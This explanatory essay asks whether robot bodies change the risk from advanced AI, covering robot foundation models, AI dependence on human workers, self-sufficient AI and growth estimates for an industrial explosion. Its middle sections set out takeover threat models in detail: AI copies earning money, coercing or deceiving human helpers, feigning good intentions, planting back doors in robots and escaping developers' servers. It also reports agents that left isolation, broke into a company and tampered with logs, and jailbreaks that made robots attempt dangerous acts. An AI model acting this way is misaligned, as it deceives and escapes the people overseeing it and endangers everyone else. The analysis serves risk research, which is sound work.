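# Does a robot body change the risk from advanced AI?

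## What a robot body adds to an AI system

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that controls a physical machine, such as a robot arm, a car, a drone or an automated warehouse. The machine senses its surroundings and acts on them. Most familiar AI systems, such as chatbots and coding assistants, have no body in this sense. They act through computers and networks, and through the people who read their output.

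Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI disagree about how much a robot body matters. Some think capable robots would end AI systems' dependence on human workers. Others think a body changes less than films and headlines suggest, because the physical world slows down any machine, however intelligent.

### How a model moves a machine

A robot works in a loop. Sensors, such as cameras and gauges that measure the angle of each joint, send readings to a computer. A program turns the readings into a decision, actuators carry it out, and the sensors measure the result. An actuator is a part that turns a signal into motion or force, such as the electric motor in a robot's elbow. Engineers also use the word more loosely for any machine that does physical work on command.

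For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the program in the middle of this loop separately for each task. The newer approach is to use a robot foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on images, language and recorded movement that can control robots across many tasks. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) surveys 89 works on the leading type and traces it back to RT-2, a Google system. Developers start with a model that has already learned from the web how pictures relate to words, then train it on robot recordings until it produces movements as well as text. People make many of these recordings by steering a robot remotely, which is slow. Developers trained one prominent model, π0, on about 10,000 hours of recordings.

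Kadam and Parsa write such a model as π(Aₜ | oₜ), a rule that gives the actions A for an observation o at time t. The observation consists of the camera images, the instruction in words, and the robot's measurements of its own body, such as its joint positions. The output is usually a "chunk", a short sequence of future movements. Chunks help because a large model may run only a few times a second, while the robot needs a new command tens of times a second. For example, if a model runs twice a second and an arm needs 50 commands a second, each chunk must hold at least 25 commands.

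The model rarely controls the motors directly. *MANGO* (2026), a paper on testing these models, describes a set-up in which the model specifies where the robot's hand should go and at what angle, and the robot's control system works out the joint movements. *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) lists model outputs ranging from symbolic plans and snippets of code, which are even further removed from the motors, to motor commands.

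*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes two Google DeepMind models that together turn an instruction into physical action. One observes the room, breaks the instruction into steps and tracks progress. The other converts each step into motor commands. When someone tells the humanoid Apollo 2 to put a watering can in a bin on the bottom shelf, it walks to a table, picks up the can, carries it to the shelves and sets it down. The planning model can manage tasks that take several minutes and hundreds of decisions.

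The computer that runs the model can be outside the robot. The successor system, Gemini Robotics 2.5, runs on remote servers and so responds with some delay, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots*. Parada also describes a smaller model that runs on the robot. Where the model runs affects safety, because cutting the network connection separates the robot from the model only if the model runs remotely.

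### Programmed robots, software agents and embodied systems

*Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), describes embodied AI as the overlap between two older technologies, classical industrial robots and AI agents. Classical industrial robots, such as the jointed arms on a car assembly line, have bodies but lack autonomy and the ability to reason. AI agents can plan and carry out tasks on a computer but have no body. An embodied AI system has a body as well as autonomy and the ability to reason. Perlo and colleagues concede that the term is partly marketing, which helps companies set new products apart from traditional robotics.

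Suppose that a box on a conveyor belt arrives ten centimetres out of place. A classical robot arm with no camera closes its gripper on empty air. An AI agent without a body can explain how to pick up the box but can't do it. An embodied AI system should detect the new position and reach for the box there. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, stresses that explaining a task and doing it are different skills. A system may correctly describe how to lift a glass but be unable to estimate the glass's weight or detect that it has begun to slip.

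Most robots at work today use the older technology. Parada writes that most either follow a program or have a human operator, and that they do narrow, repetitive jobs. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories in 2025, and factories installed more than 600,000 that year. Few of these robots could do anything useful outside the task they were set up for.

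Robots include arms, self-driving vehicles, drones, wheeled machines, four-legged walkers and humanoids. A single model can now control several of these types. Kadam and Parsa describe one that controls walkers, drones, wheeled robots and cars, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* presents one for robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids. The human shape has no special importance for risk. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects an automated economy to rely on robotic arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, with tools bolted directly to the machines because no hand has to grip them.

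A building can also serve as an AI system's body. *Physical AI* counts a system as physical if it observes real conditions, acts on them and uses the results to guide its next step, wherever its sensors and motors are. One example is an AI controller that shaped the superheated gas inside an experimental fusion reactor by adjusting the machine's magnets. An automated factory also qualifies when one AI system reads its instruments and runs its equipment. This wider definition is the one that matters for risk, and an AI system can easily come to meet it. An AI agent gains a body, without needing a robot, if it takes control of a plant's equipment over a network and can read the instruments there.

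### Three ways a body could change the risk

A system's risk profile describes which harms it could cause, how likely and how severe they are, how fast they would happen, and whether people could reverse them. These factors can vary independently. A delivery robot that sometimes bumps into pedestrians causes frequent but minor harm, and its owner can withdraw it the same afternoon. A system that could shut down a region's electricity might never do so, but if it did, the damage would be severe and fast. Calling one of these systems "riskier" than the other is of very little use to a regulator unless it is clear which factor is meant.

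The most obvious thing a body adds is the ability to harm people directly. Perlo and colleagues point out that embodied systems can hit, cut and maim, by accident or on purpose. Software without a body can injure people only through a person who follows its bad advice or a machine it manages to control. A robot also inherits weaknesses from the language model inside it. Researchers have used "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, to make robots attempt dangerous acts. A robot's mistakes are also harder to reverse. Programmers can restart a simulation from a saved state, but *Physical AI* notes that a spilled chemical or a broken component cannot easily be undone. Still, a single robot can hurt only the people within its reach, and Perlo and colleagues acknowledge that many of the risks they list are extensions of risks from AI without a body.

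A body could also reduce human dependence, meaning how much AI systems need people to run power plants, chip factories and mines and to make repairs. AI systems now depend on people almost completely for this work, which acts as an unplanned safeguard. An AI system that disabled the workforce would soon lose its own electricity and spare parts, and people who wanted to stop a system could refuse to maintain it. Robots able to do this work would weaken both restraints. The extreme case is self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if all humans were gone. Reducing dependence would mainly affect reversibility, because people would lose one way to undo a mistake.

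Finally, robots might speed up industrial growth. If machines could build more machines without human labour, each year's output could add to the next year's workforce, and production might accelerate into what Binder and others call an industrial explosion. This would change how severe the harm could be and how quickly it could happen. Binder gives a military example in which production doubles every year, so a country with a two-year head start makes four times as much as its rival. In that case, the harm might come from the people who own the machines, even if every AI system stayed under human control.

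These changes can happen separately. A humanoid robot with a kitchen knife adds only to direct physical harm. An unstaffed power station may considerably reduce AI's dependence on people without ever injuring anyone. Production could also start growing well before AI becomes independent of people. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, and workers from the other 19 moved over to it, production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. An assessment that covers only physical injury would miss most of these effects.

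### The two positions

The argument that robot bodies would transform the risk starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI able to do the work that humans do at a competitive cost. Remote jobs already include animation and mechanical engineering, which require spatial reasoning and physical prediction, so a system that could do every remote job could also operate a robot. Hardware is not a major obstacle. People have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines, which shows that an ordinary machine can do skilled work when something competent controls it. Robots would also be cheap: one that costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Robots can also learn practical skills without relying only on human teachers. Kadam and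 Parsa report a method by which robots learn partly from their own attempts at jobs such as folding laundry and making espresso; on the hardest job, it more than doubled output and roughly halved failures. Binder calculates from US industrial statistics that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year with no new technology. If that is right, the period in which AI systems need people could end within years of AGI, and any country that held back would fall behind its rivals.

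Those who stress physical limits reply that intelligence is not the only scarce input. Robots need motors, gearboxes, batteries and chips, which come from factories that took years to build. Those factories depend on suppliers, mines and power lines that have their own delays. They also depend heavily on tacit knowledge, which workers have but nobody has written down, so a model cannot learn it from text. Robotics research gives this view some support. According to *Physical AI*, a larger model does not by itself remove the constraints of acting in the world, where sensors give only a partial picture and a correct estimate is useless if it arrives too late. Kadam and Parsa report that when developers tested what had helped the robot model π0.5, recordings from other robots and places mattered for its work in unfamiliar homes, while web data had no statistically significant effect on overall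 success. Binder also expects a slow start, because machine tools are in short supply and electricity generation would take about four years to double. On this view, robots will bring accidents and some new kinds of misuse, but AI systems will still need people for a long time, which will give people time to notice trouble and respond.

Much of the dispute is therefore about whether the slow steps, such as building power stations, would take a few years or several decades in total. The participants also disagree about how much unwritten know-how machines could learn by trial and error, though none of them thinks that today's AI systems could run a chip factory alone.

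### What different kinds of evidence can settle

No one has ever observed a self-sufficient AI or an economy without workers, so all the evidence on the largest claims is indirect. An argument can show that a scenario is consistent and identify the premise it most depends on, such as Binder's step from remote work to robot work, but it can't show how likely the scenario is. Growth calculations derive a rate from assumptions and are useful for finding which inputs would limit growth. Binder's annual doubling follows if machines can replace all labour in production, but the calculation doesn't show whether they can.

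Production records provide a check on such figures. According to IFR, the world's stock of industrial robots grew by 9% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about eight years. This growth reflects human workers and ordinary demand. The maximum rate could be much higher, but past records cannot show how much higher.

Experiments come closest to testing what a machine can do, but success in a laboratory can mislead. Kadam and Parsa review evidence that some models with near-perfect scores on standard tests fail after small changes to the scene. Deployed robots face real conditions, but only in jobs that companies thought suitable for them, and how much their success shows depends on the job. UA.News reported that Apollo 2 robots "assembled" components in Mercedes-Benz plants with a 96% success rate. A Russian-language report on the same trial, kv.by's *Google анонсировала ИИ-модель Gemini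 Robotics 2.5*, described the robots' work as sorting parts into trays for the assembly line. Success at sorting parts is weak evidence that robots could build a car.

In crisis exercises, officials or company staff act out an emergency. These exercises test people more than machines, and can reveal slow decisions and confusion over who has the authority to shut something down. Because the organisers choose the emergency, the results don't show how likely it is. Expert forecasts do give probabilities and dates, which can eventually be checked against events. Until then, they mostly reflect how persuasive the experts found the other evidence, and people who are good at predicting elections or next year's robot sales may not be good at predicting an unprecedented event.

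## Arguments about what AI can do without robots

Whether an AI system needs robots depends on what it is trying to do. It might need none to take power over people, but it would need a great many to outlive them. Improving its own abilities falls somewhere in between. The arguments on each point depend heavily on one or two premises.

### Power with people as the hands

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by the AI-risk writer Holden Karnofsky, makes the case that AI systems could defeat humanity without having bodies. Karnofsky does not ask why AI systems would turn against people. He supposes that a great many of them do, that they coordinate, and that each can do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do. His argument, slightly condensed, runs as follows:

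Premise 1: Once a developer has trained such a system, the same computers can run an enormous number of copies of it.

Premise 2: The copies can earn money online and use it to rent more computers.

Premise 3: They can get people to act for them, through payment, deception, threats or promises of good treatment later.

Premise 4: With money and human allies they can acquire property where nobody can switch them off, and build up weapons and equipment there.

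Conclusion: AI systems that start without bodies could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of humanity.

Premise 1 rests on arithmetic. Karnofsky supposes that training the first such system takes about 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computing power used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each, equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. A more recent estimate is lower but is based on existing hardware. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, calculate that once AI systems match expert AI researchers at today's running costs, one leading developer's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ.

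The claim that the copies could earn money also looks sound, at least at first. Anyone can rent a server without turning up in person, and a system that can do remote work can sell it. But hundreds of millions of new workers would drive down the price of whatever they sold, so the copies would earn less in total than a programmer's current salary multiplied by their number.

Premise 3 has people doing the work that robots would otherwise do. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares an AI in this position to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might need only a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory. The comparison supports the premise less than it first appears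 to, because a crime boss usually enters prison with an organisation already in place, and even then people who work for one sometimes go to the police. Anyone an AI recruits might talk, refuse or change sides, which a robot under its control would not do.

People could do more for an AI than run a few errands. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, discusses an extreme case in which workers wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Cotra works at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Lee is a journalist who has covered self-driving cars and delivery robots for years. Lee thinks an AI could in principle run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything people do affordably, but he doubts that people would put up with it. Their willingness is the main thing the AI would lack, since it would already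 have the knowledge and need workers only for their eyes and hands.

The argument depends most on premise 4. Karnofsky imagines an "AI headquarters" that human allies rent or buy in their own names. AI systems might instead exploit security holes in their developer's servers and fake the appearance of normal work, or strike a deal with a government. Chan and colleagues describe a recent incident which shows that software can already break out of its enclosure and try to hide what it did. OpenAI set about 1,200 AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests, isolated from one another. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. The incident is much weaker evidence that AI systems could hold territory. Chan and colleagues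 suggest only that more capable systems might maintain lasting networks outside a developer's control.

Robots also reappear towards the end of Karnofsky's story, when the headquarters builds factories, drones and other military equipment. AI systems may also take over robots that companies already use. His argument is good evidence that an AI doesn't need a body at the start, but it does not show that an AI could defeat humanity without machines. "Defeat" also covers both enslaving or containing people, who could then still run the power stations, and killing them, in which case somebody or something else would have to run the stations.

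### Which parts of self-improvement need hands

Karnofsky deliberately assumes AI systems no cleverer than people, but they may become cleverer. In an "intelligence explosion", AI speeds up its own progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, written for the research organisation Forethought, distinguish three feedback loops that could produce one. In the software loop, AI systems improve the algorithms, data and training methods used to produce the next AI systems. In the chip technology loop, they design better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI systems and robots make more chips, which includes mining and transporting the raw materials and building and running the factories.

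The table gives their estimates, which they call very rough. "Effective compute" is the amount of computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. The probabilities don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

| Loop | Physical work | Main delay | Chance that this loop alone keeps accelerating | Room to increase effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | None beyond keeping existing computers running | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About 10¹²-fold |
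| Chip technology | Laboratory experiments and changes to factories | Refitting factories and making new chips: many months | About 65% | About 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Nearly all of it | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

Davidson and colleagues classify chip technology as purely cognitive work, which is a little generous, since they also acknowledge that hardware research needs physical experiments. But more than half of the room for improvement in these figures, counted in factors of ten, is in the software loop, which needs no physical labor. An AI system without robots would therefore not soon run out of things to improve. It is uncertain whether software progress could keep accelerating while the number of chips stayed the same.

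Much depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. If r is 1.2, doubling research effort makes software about 2.3 times as efficient. The same chips can then run about 2.3 times as many AI researchers, so the next doubling arrives sooner. If r is 0.5, software becomes only 1.4 times as efficient and progress slows. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months of full automation.

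Something else might well get in the way. Researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this directly:

Ȧ = θ · A^φ · F(K, L)^λ

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and Ȧ is how fast it improves. K is the computing power available for research, and L is the research labour, human or AI. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, λ accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work in parallel, and θ is a constant. The function F combines computing power and labour into research effort. Its key property is σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more thinking can replace more experiments.

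Whitfill and Wu hold the stock of chips, K, fixed and let AI labour grow as the algorithms improve. If σ is above 1, additional research labour can make up for the lack of additional chips, and growth becomes explosive when φ + λ > 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Growth then becomes explosive only if φ > 1, which they find fairly implausible because it implies that a constant number of human researchers would have been enough to cause an explosion.

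Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, by examining how the ratio of chips to staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. In the simplest version σ was 2.58, which means labour substitutes easily for chips. In a second version, they reasoned that larger models need larger tests, so they counted how many near-full-size experiments a company could afford. This gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking achieves nothing without extra experiments. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no company-by-company data on research computing. They assumed it was always one third of training computing, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024.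 They warn that if the ratio has changed a lot, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

AI systems have already begun to help develop better AI, with no robots involved. According to Anthropic, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work under only high-level supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Chan and colleagues, who cite these figures, judge that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion but are probably approaching it.

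Robots matter to AI self-improvement mainly if software progress stalls. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual scenario in which better software and chip designs are not enough to produce far-superhuman AI, which arrives only after a long industrial expansion. The speed of that expansion would depend on robots. They would also change who holds power, because the expansion would need mines, energy and construction in many countries, whereas a software explosion would favour whoever already owned the most chips and the best algorithms. In the rapid scenario, software improves dramatically within months and the resulting AI systems then find ways to build chip factories faster, so a lack of robots would give people very little extra time.

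### Whether an AI could outlive the people who run its machines

A very capable AI would still be running on somebody's electricity. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, built an argument on this fact in response to a claim by Yudkowsky that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could look like everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Its premises are these:

Premise 1: AI systems need a constant supply of electricity and spare parts, and they need new chips about every five to seven years.

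Premise 2: People run the grid and make the parts, and much of the necessary skill exists only in the minds of engineers.

Premise 3: An AI with long-term goals has to survive in order to pursue them.

Such an AI would therefore be risking its own survival if it killed everyone before proving that it could do all this work itself.

AI Impacts responds to several possible objections. An AI might work out the missing skills by reasoning, but its survival would then depend on abilities it had never tested. Robots with perfect hands would help but would not be enough, since most people have good hands and cannot make a chip. The AI could practise first, but it would have to manufacture semiconductors or maintain its own grid, which people would spot much more easily than a lie about its intentions. It could try to enslave or persuade the skilled workers, but it would need all the relevant ones,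 and they live all over the world. Finally, an AI might not care about surviving. If it had no long-term goals, however, it would also have less reason to seize control.

The argument appeared on the forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* ("TAI" is short for transformative AI), and some readers there were not persuaded. One objected that an AI competent enough to kill everyone at once would also be competent enough to secure its independence beforehand. That may be true, but the AI would still need independence first, which is the point that matters for robots. Another reader expected the easiest route to self-sufficiency to involve keeping some people alive and working, possibly for generations. Dependence on people restrains an AI only if the AI understands that dependence, and the most troubling reply described a weaker system that might not. It might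 seize data centres, communications and power without thinking through the consequences, cause a catastrophe, and discover only later that nobody was left to maintain it.

Other critics dispute Premise 2. Suppose everyone dies and leaves behind one AI with the abilities of a brilliant human scientist, running on a single chip, with a solar panel and two remotely controlled robots. It would not need to make chips for a long time, because homes and data centres contain hundreds of millions of them. Solar panels last 25 to 30 years. The robots could build cruder robots out of car parts, which could help build more, and each salvaged chip could run another copy of the AI, powered by a salvaged panel. When chips ran short, the AI could make more using a method too slow for commercial factories, such as electron-beam lithography. This method draws circuits with a beam of electrons and needs far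 simpler equipment than the most advanced chip factories use.

Sceptics respond that the grid would fail within days or weeks. Rooftop solar panels would get round this only if a capable AI could control a few robots using a handful of chips rather than a whole data centre. Sceptics also expect each generation of improvised robots to be clumsier than the one that built it, while the original machines wear out. The outcome therefore depends on how much computing power such an AI would need and whether its robots could produce replacements faster than they broke, and nobody knows either. AI Impacts estimates that chips would last five to seven years, whereas its critics think that carefully cooled or unused chips could last for decades. Scavenging makes the AI's position less hopeless than AI Impacts suggests, but relying on it would still be a gamble and would require at least a few working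 robots on the first day.

Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, argues in *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* that to go on existing in a world without people, an AI would need machines that operate independently of humans. Without robots, it could still kill everyone and itself, or rule the world by making people do the work. In Yudkowsky's scenarios, the machines are microscopic, self-copying nanotechnology that an AI could build quickly and in secret. Many people doubt that such machines are possible, so Turchin describes a scenario without them, in which the AI takes control of one country through human puppets, builds a robot economy there, and then attacks everyone else with biological and nuclear weapons and drones.

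The AI is most exposed during the middle stage. Turchin thinks the robots might take about a year to build, with chip factories as the main difficulty. He also thinks the robot economy would eventually have to become comparable in size to the world economy. Other countries could see the robot economy and bomb it. A year is very optimistic for chip factories, since Davidson and colleagues expect new ones to take years, and longer construction would give other countries more chances to notice.

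But visibility protects people only if what they see alarms them. *One does not simply replace the humans* considers an AI that feigns good intentions so that people will help it build robots. The essay stresses that this would take a long time, since the AI would have to control everything from silicon mining to final assembly. Yet companies may build much of that supply chain anyway, for profit, in which case the AI would only have to wait. Karnofsky also imagines people unwittingly manufacturing robots with hidden back doors. A secret robot army in one country would stand out today, but it might not in an economy that already had robots in every warehouse and substation.

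### Self-sufficient AI and the number of people it needs

All these arguments refer to self-sufficient AI. In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) defines this as AI systems that could keep multiplying indefinitely after everyone has died, not only until the existing chips and spare parts run out.

To meet the definition, AI systems would need robots to repair the power lines and the buildings that house the chips, just to keep running. At first the AI systems could multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Eventually they would need more hardware, and robots would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new power stations. Over longer periods the AI systems would have to cope with scarce materials, pollution from their own industry, and rare events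 such as magnetic storms that can damage power grids.

The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI systems could do in principle. An AI might be capable of running a power station by remote control, but if people were still doing that work by hand when they died, the AI might not get robots into place in time. Cotra considers this a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate as fast as they can once the technology allows, and anyone who expects slower automation has a real disagreement with her about the future.

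In another Planned Obsolescence post she breaks the path into stages. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines could produce at least some output with all the people gone. It reaches "parity" when losing the AI systems would slow it more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. No major sector has ever reached adequacy. Modern farms depend on tractors and harvesters, but if nobody could do farm work, the machines would stand idle and everyone would starve. Cotra thinks AI research is close to adequacy. She expects AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power plants, to get there later because it depends on manufacturing enough actuators and putting AI in charge of them. Between those dates, AI systems might be far better than people at research and still need people to keep them running.

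Cotra links self-sufficiency to human extinction for the reason AI Impacts gives: AI systems that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would stop working too. She does not link it to takeover. AI systems could plausibly seize control of the world and hold it while people still did essential physical work. They might then become self-sufficient by forcing people to build what they lacked. So it would be a mistake to treat the absence of robots as evidence that takeover is impossible, and Cotra warns against delaying safety measures until AI is obviously self-sufficient.

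For the years before AI is fully self-sufficient, Cotra proposes measuring how many people are needed to sustain the current population of AI systems. No one has calculated this number, but she guesses it is in the tens of millions. She would like researchers to map every step of AI production, count the people and robots at each step, and track the total over time.

Suppose an AI still needed 20 million human workers, scattered across dozens of countries. If it wanted to dispense with the rest of humanity, it would have to keep nearly all of these workers alive and obedient, and a strike in a few critical trades could stop it. If it needed only 2,000, a single well-armed group could hold them all captive in one town, and a recruiter who won over one person in a million worldwide would have about 8,000 to choose from. This is why Cotra says that once the number reaches thousands or hundreds,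 a few coerced people or willing defectors become very important to takeover scenarios. The skills involved matter too, because an AI that could talk anyone through the work over an earpiece could use almost anybody, while jobs that require years of experience in a chip factory would limit it to particular people.

Cotra imagines millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining tasks. Lee doubts that the number of people could fall that low while AI systems still needed any, because those tasks would be spread across so many places. A machine may do 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, but someone has to be in Chile to do the other 1%, and similar jobs exist in logging, cable repair and a vast range of other trades. He adds that an AI that needed only a thousand human bodies could instead use unreliable humanoid robots that broke down every week, and keep repairing them.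 If Lee is right, the number might stay in the millions for a long time and then drop abruptly to zero, so there might be no long period in which AI systems depended on only a few thousand people. Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within about a decade, and Lee within about five decades.

### Know-how that nobody wrote down

Lee's other main argument concerns tacit knowledge. If everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, Lee thinks the rest of humanity would quite possibly take decades to restart the factories. This is because thousands of people in Taiwan know very specific things, such as the settings a certain machine needs to avoid a certain problem. If billions of people with working hands and a complete library would struggle for decades, better robots alone would not be enough for an AI in the same position. The argument assumes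 that the AI would know roughly what the textbooks contain and would learn at about a human pace.

Cotra challenges both assumptions. She argues that companies will have trained AI systems on this unwritten knowledge because automating a skilled Taiwanese worker's job is profitable. AI systems may also become very good at learning unfamiliar tasks. They could then study the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error.

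Lee questions how large the profit would be. Chip factories have probably automated most of their routine work already, and replacing the remaining staff would save their salaries but might not make the machines run faster. Cotra answers that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply, and a shortage of trained people is one obstacle to new factories elsewhere. Lee accepts that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on know-how is what limits them. He also admits that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. Davidson and colleagues lend him some support, since they expect chip research to be harder to automate than software, partly because specialists outside the AI companies pass their knowledge from master to apprentice, so developers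 cannot easily collect it as training data.

Cotra's point about training is persuasive for the most valuable steps in chipmaking, but less so for the thousands of suppliers of chemicals, valves and spare parts, where automation would earn less. When the moderator, Clara Collier, raised this problem, Cotra answered that general-purpose robots would handle most such tasks, much as a single language model now handles many kinds of writing. Her case therefore depends on a kind of robot that does not yet exist. Training also takes place while the experts are still at work, so it helps only an AI that has spent years in the factories before it acts.

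An AI that had lost its human experts would have to learn to make chips by trial and error before its existing chips wore out. Each attempt would take materials and machine time. If the chips lasted five to seven years and the factories took decades to restart, the AI would fail. If it learned several times faster than people do, or kept its chips working for thirty years, it might succeed. Lee's thought experiment cannot settle which would happen, because it is about people who start from nothing after a sudden loss. An AI that planned ahead would arrange to learn everything from the experts before losing them.

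### Human dependence as a deterrent

Together, the survival arguments show that dependence on humans would deter an AI only if it has long-term goals and understands what keeps it running. The deterrent could work even if the AI did not care about people and its developers had failed to give it good values.

The deterrent has large gaps. It does little against an AI that wants to rule people and leave them working, the outcome Turchin describes as possible without robots. It does not deter a reckless system that fails to look ahead. It also protects the workforce as a whole much better than it protects any individual, since an AI would still need some electricians long after it could do without most of humanity.

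Human rulers face a similar restraint, because governments and armies need many people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and officials can refuse. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key functions of the state could reduce the cooperation anyone would need to seize or consolidate power. Software can replace some officials, but replacing soldiers, prison guards or power workers takes physical machines.

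If depending on people deters AI systems from harming them, robots would weaken that deterrent even if they never hurt anyone. Suppose robots did the work of replacing transformers, clearing branches from power lines and changing worn parts in chip factories. They might work for a decade without injuring anyone, and spare many workers from dangerous jobs. But as robots took over this work, any AI system running on that grid would need fewer people to keep it running, and so would have less practical reason to leave people unharmed.

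## Calculations of how fast machines could build more machines

How soon AI systems could do without human workers depends partly on how fast machines could build more machines. Several researchers have tried to calculate this, and most conclude that once machines can do every job, the machine economy could double about once a year. The strongest objections are to the assumption that machines can do every job.

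### Three stages of an industrial explosion

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), which Davidson and Hadshar call a rough research note, divides the process into three stages: AI-directed human labour, autonomous robot factories and nanotechnology. In the first stage, AI coordinates whole factories and gives instructions to ordinary workers, much like the workers with earpieces whom Cotra and Lee discuss. This might raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become roughly twice as productive, since the best people in a firm already produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management would triple output, which is about the gap between top firms and average ones. The number of manual workers might also double as AI took over office jobs. These factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

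A tenfold rise in output is probably too high an estimate. Top firms are ahead partly because they have better equipment, which advice over an earpiece can't supply. A tenfold rise would also need far more steel and electricity, however well people worked. But even a threefold rise would be remarkable, and this stage needs no robots.

The second stage begins when robots and other machines can do all the physical work, including making more machines. Some machines would cut gears and others would build the gear-cutting machines, so a large group of factories could together reproduce everything they contained, even though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this workforce would at first double in about a year, using today's physical technology and plenty of AI to run it, whereas the latest doubling of the world's robots took six years. They expect this stage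 to begin after an intelligence explosion and to move more slowly, because a developer can run millions of copies of a new AI system immediately, while even a perfect robot design would take years to manufacture in the millions.

Each doubling would take less time if robots became cheaper to make. Costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, and Davidson and Hadshar collect estimates of how many times production must double before the cost halves. The figure is about three for the economy as a whole, between two and ten for energy industries, and only 0.2 for computer chips, a famous exception. For robots they settle on one to five. Suppose the figure is three and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three would take six months each, and the three after that three months each. However many doublings followed, the total would stay under six years (3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …),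 or under ten if it took five doublings to halve the cost. Physical limits would eventually stop the doublings, but the early ones would take most of the time.

In the third stage, very small machines would build almost anything that physics permits. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the shortest doubling time that machines could reach. The comparison shows that animals with brains can multiply that fast, but it is much weaker evidence about an economy, because rats find their food ready-made and produce only offspring.

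### How quickly a robot could pay for itself

One simple way to estimate the doubling time of robots is to calculate how long one robot takes to earn the price of another. Binder divides a robot's $30,000 price by the $30 an hour that its work is worth, which gives 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. A $300,000 robot would need 10,000 hours, or about 14 months. A $30,000 robot that worked at a third of human speed would need 18 weeks.

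Davidson and Hadshar assume a more expensive robot, at $100,000. It works three times as many hours as a person and, with good AI in control, does twice as much per hour. It would therefore replace six workers who each earn $40,000 a year, and would pay for itself in five months.

However, the number of robots could not double that quickly. The price of a robot covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, the number of factories would have to double too, and each owner would have one year to earn back the cost instead of ten. Factories also take one to two years to build, and a five-month doubling would require finishing them in weeks. Davidson and Hadshar think both problems become small at a doubling time of about two years. They then roughly halve this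 figure because they assume that half the current cost of making a robot is pay for engineers, managers and others whose mental work AI could do instead.

The paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that robots would not have to finance their own growth. Investors would keep funding robots that paid for themselves in months until the market was full, so the only limit before then would be how fast factories could make them. The payback calculation also uses today's wages, which reflect a shortage of workers that robots would end. For both reasons, payback time is a poor guide to how fast companies could get robots, though it is a good guide to whether they would want them.

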